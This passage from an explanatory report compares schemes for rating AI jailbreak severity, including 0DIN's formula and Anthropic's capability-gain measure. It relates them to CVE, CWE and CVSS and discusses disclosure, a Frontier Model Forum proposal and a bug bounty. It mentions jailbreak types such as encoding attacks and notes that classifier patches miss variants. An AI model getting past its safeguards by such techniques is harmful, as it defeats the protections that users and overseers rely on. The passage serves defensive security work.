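where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and F the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. This score rises when the same attack works on many companies' models. On Anthropic's scale, the availability of similar help elsewhere lowers the capability gain, so the two systems could rank the same pair of jailbreaks in opposite orders.

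### Why severity doesn't define a class for fixes

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. If a jailbreak makes a model find the same flaw today, the capability gain is 0, because every scanner detects it.

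We can write this as

gain(t) = max(0, m − b(t)),

where m is the difficulty of the hardest flaw the jailbroken model can find and b(t) is the difficulty of the hardest flaw that widely available tools can find at time t. The jailbreak and the model determine m. As other tools improve, b(t) rises and the gain shrinks, even though the model's behavior stays the same.

A developer has no reason to change the fix because the severity changed. An input classifier that blocked the technique in 2021 would still block it today and would miss the same variants. Conversely, an encoding attack and a request for code repairs could both be rated CJS-2 and need different fixes. Severity is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but not for deciding which attacks to include in the training data or hold out for testing.

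A technique can deserve attention despite a low score. If a request that finds a known flaw such as Log4Shell would also find an unknown flaw of similar importance, its severity would jump when someone tried it on the right code. Developers should therefore score both the reported result and the worst result the technique could plausibly produce.

### Separate catalogs for flaws and weaknesses

Software security handles these questions separately. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each flaw its own number, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogs the types of mistake that cause flaws, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modeled its draft on CVSS.

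Log4Shell has one CVE number but falls under several CWE weakness types, including the unsafe handling of untrusted data. Patching it didn't remove the same weaknesses from other programs. The first patch was incomplete for Log4j itself, and a closely related flaw received its own CVE number within days. Security teams would not describe that first patch as a fix for the whole weakness type.

In these terms, Amazon's report is like a CVE entry, and Anthropic's 99% figure applies to that entry. The proposed severity scale corresponds to CVSS. Jailbreaks still lack an agreed counterpart to CWE that would record the wider class and its variants. The taxonomies discussed earlier are candidates, but they put the same attack in different classes.

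The comparison has limits. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code, change them and explain why the flaw is gone. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to specific lines, so developers have to estimate from samples how well a fix works. In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's AI Security Institute explores with the National Cyber Security Centre how far cybersecurity methods, particularly vulnerability disclosure, can help with AI safeguards.

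How jailbreaks are disclosed affects how much anyone learns about their variants. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes developers who listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete reporting routes. CNAS recommends a standing government process that would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, then test them on models from different companies. Repeating those tests after a fix would provide much of the evidence missing from the June case.

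### The scale and the bug bounty by December 2026

On November 10, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely resemble parts of Anthropic's draft. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have seats on the group's board (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025), so the proposal probably grew out of the same work. Developers had not adopted it as a standard as of November.

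Anthropic had also opened a program on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. The submissions could include variants of Amazon's technique. Figures on how many of those variants got past the new classifier would be the most direct public evidence of whether the patch transferred to them.
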